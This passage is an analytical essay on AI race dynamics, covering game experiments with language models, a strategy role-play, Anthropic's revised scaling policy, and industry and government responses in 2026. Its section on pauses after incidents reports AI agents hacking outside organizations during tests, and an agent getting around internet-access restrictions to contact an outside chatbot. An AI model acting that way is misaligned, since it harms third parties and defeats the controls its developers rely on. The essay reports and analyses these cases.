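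It is unclear how well the seven language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 questions about it to a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it gave the correct next state of the race only 22% of the time and the correct expected payoff only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then altered Qwen's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the rules were the same in both cases.

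Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although Gan's model and most versions of the 2013 model predict more danger as projects join. This is a poor test of that prediction because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

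### Role-play with governments and companies

Role-play exercises include some of what these experiments leave out, such as treaties, spying and war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an earlier version, which its designers had already run 30 times.

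Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep its choices secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

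No team ever delayed this final step because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Company teams urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it in their own research. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a large research programme chose to cheat.

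In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of such sabotage will deter a leader, but in these games the leader had carried on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a guarantee of each state's independence, agreed before anyone finished, was critical to a good outcome. That fits the 2013 model, in which a leader can be more careful if the runner-up has less to fear from defeat.

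Players did sometimes pause before AI reached the most advanced level, and those games often ended better. The best results came when teams recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and then signed treaties with strict verification. Hasty negotiations near the end usually failed. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint is easier to start before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

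Players may have refused to delay at the last moment partly because of the game's format. The game stops soon after deployment, so they have little reason to protect what comes afterward, and a bad dice roll does no real harm. Some players may also have wanted to see how the story ended.

The game has other limitations as evidence. The three facilitators helped design it, judged the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe or the United States, including those who represented China, and many worked in AI or were training to do so. The game was also meant to teach people about catastrophic risk. The games show which sequences of events informed people find plausible, but the share of games with a given outcome is not an estimate of that outcome's probability.

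### Anthropic's condition on a lead

AI companies have something to lose by slowing down, so we can learn more from their decisions than from a game. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would delay developing or releasing a model if it could not put adequate protections in place. It replaced this policy on 24 February 2026, and The Edge Singapore reported that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous AI if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

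Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave a similar reason, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

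The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, but does not promise to do so alone. An appendix lists further commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix.

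Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise strong protections, with a clause that let it relax them if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones, but now promises weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause alone. One commenter conceded that an earlier statement did not explicitly promise this, but thought it would be odd to read it any other way.

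Anthropic's policy fits several models at once. In the appendix, Anthropic promises to be careful if its rivals are, as a project in a stag hunt would. What the policy says about having a lead resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which the leader becomes safer as the gap widens. But when Anthropic argues against pausing alone, it assumes that its rivals would carry on regardless, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma or in Tan's model.

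The conditions may also rarely be met. Leads on the Epoch index usually last only weeks, and Anthropic might not consider such short leads significant. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is large enough and whether its rivals are careful enough, so a company that never intended to slow down could sign the same text.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but became more positive after a closer look. They think Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

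Such reports could help rivals hold back together by revealing capabilities that would otherwise stay hidden. However, Anthropic mostly assesses itself, chooses what to leave out, and calls for outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will drop their own promises to pause without becoming more open in return.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

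According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. The letter sought government help with coordination that Anthropic had said it could not achieve alone.

The letter's request makes most sense if the signatories think the obstacle is a lack of trust or verification, as in a stag hunt. But they do not decide how fast companies move, so the letter is evidence of what experts want, not of how competitors behave. Critics of such proposals warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

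### Pauses after incidents

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 followed accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August.

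Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably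 stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

Neither company made these pauses conditional on what the other did. This counts against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence of a stag hunt either. Both companies had a more direct reason to pause after their systems attacked outsiders. The attacks could lead to lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers, and the companies could not safely continue the same tests until they had fixed the faults.

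Losses of this kind fall mainly on the company that causes the accident. They are more like the setback in the human race game, or the liability that Tan recommends, than a shared catastrophe. They can slow a company down even if it ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals.

The pauses also provide a limited test of Tan's prediction that a small AI disaster would not slow the race. These incidents slowed two of the leading companies, but only partly and for a matter of weeks. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Tan could fairly answer that the companies were repairing their systems and had not changed their minds about the race. It is still unknown whether they would accept a delay long enough to lose their position.

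### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

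Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to slow frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

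Amodei's plan has the form one would expect in a stag hunt. Anthropic makes itself easier to observe, invites its rivals to do the same, and waits to slow down until others agree. Altman's reply resembles the copying in the human experiment, although this time a company copied a precaution. Evaluators inside a company could also shorten how long new capabilities stay hidden, if the company lets them tell outsiders what they find.

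But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down alone. The part they agreed to carry out is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress. Amodei's position in September therefore matched Anthropic's policy in February. The company would do some things by itself, but a sustained slowdown depended on the others.

Zuckerberg's answer raises the possibility that companies may be careful enough without coordinating, if each delays its own dangerous models because an accident would be expensive. This is plausible for accidents that mainly harm the company and its customers, but less so for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because the company would bear only a small part of the loss.

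### Washington and Beijing

Governments took their first joint steps in the same month. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it simply an AI dialogue.

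A channel for incidents could prevent one state from mistaking an accident for an attack, and talks could reveal whether both governments would accept restraint. These would be useful first steps in a stag hunt, but they would be just as useful to two governments that meant to keep racing and wanted to avoid a war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built nuclear weapons. Trump said around this time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If he meant it, the American government either preferred the race or did not yet believe that China would slow down too.

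Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, noting that it commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but contains no penalties.

The Accord might still make development safer if the audits lead companies to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Audits could also give each company better evidence about its rivals if the auditors share some of their findings. But the signatories had other reasons to agree, since a voluntary accord may reassure customers and investors and make a stricter law seem less urgent.

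### What a public pledge is worth

A public call for caution does not reveal which game the companies are playing or what the speaker will do, because almost everyone in a race has a reason to make one, including a project that intends to hurry. In both versions of the first example, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a hasty project does better if it can persuade its rival to slow down.

This weakens Fearon's suggestion that talking is enough in a stag hunt. A project that cannot tell what its rival prefers has to look for actions by the rival that would put it at a disadvantage if it planned to race.

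By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than any endorsement of Amodei's essay, and letting evaluators into a company is somewhere in between. But a company can give something up for several reasons. OpenAI shelved the model because it had failed the company's own tests, and might have done so even without competitors.

A better test would be a company that slowed down without a recent accident or a legal threat, while rivals were close enough to overtake it. If the rivals then sped up, that would be strong evidence against a stag hunt. If they slowed down a little, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because rivals in Gan's model also slow down a little even though each chooses only for itself. To show that they had moved to joint restraint, the rivals would have to slow down about as much as the first company and stay slow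 when they could overtake it.
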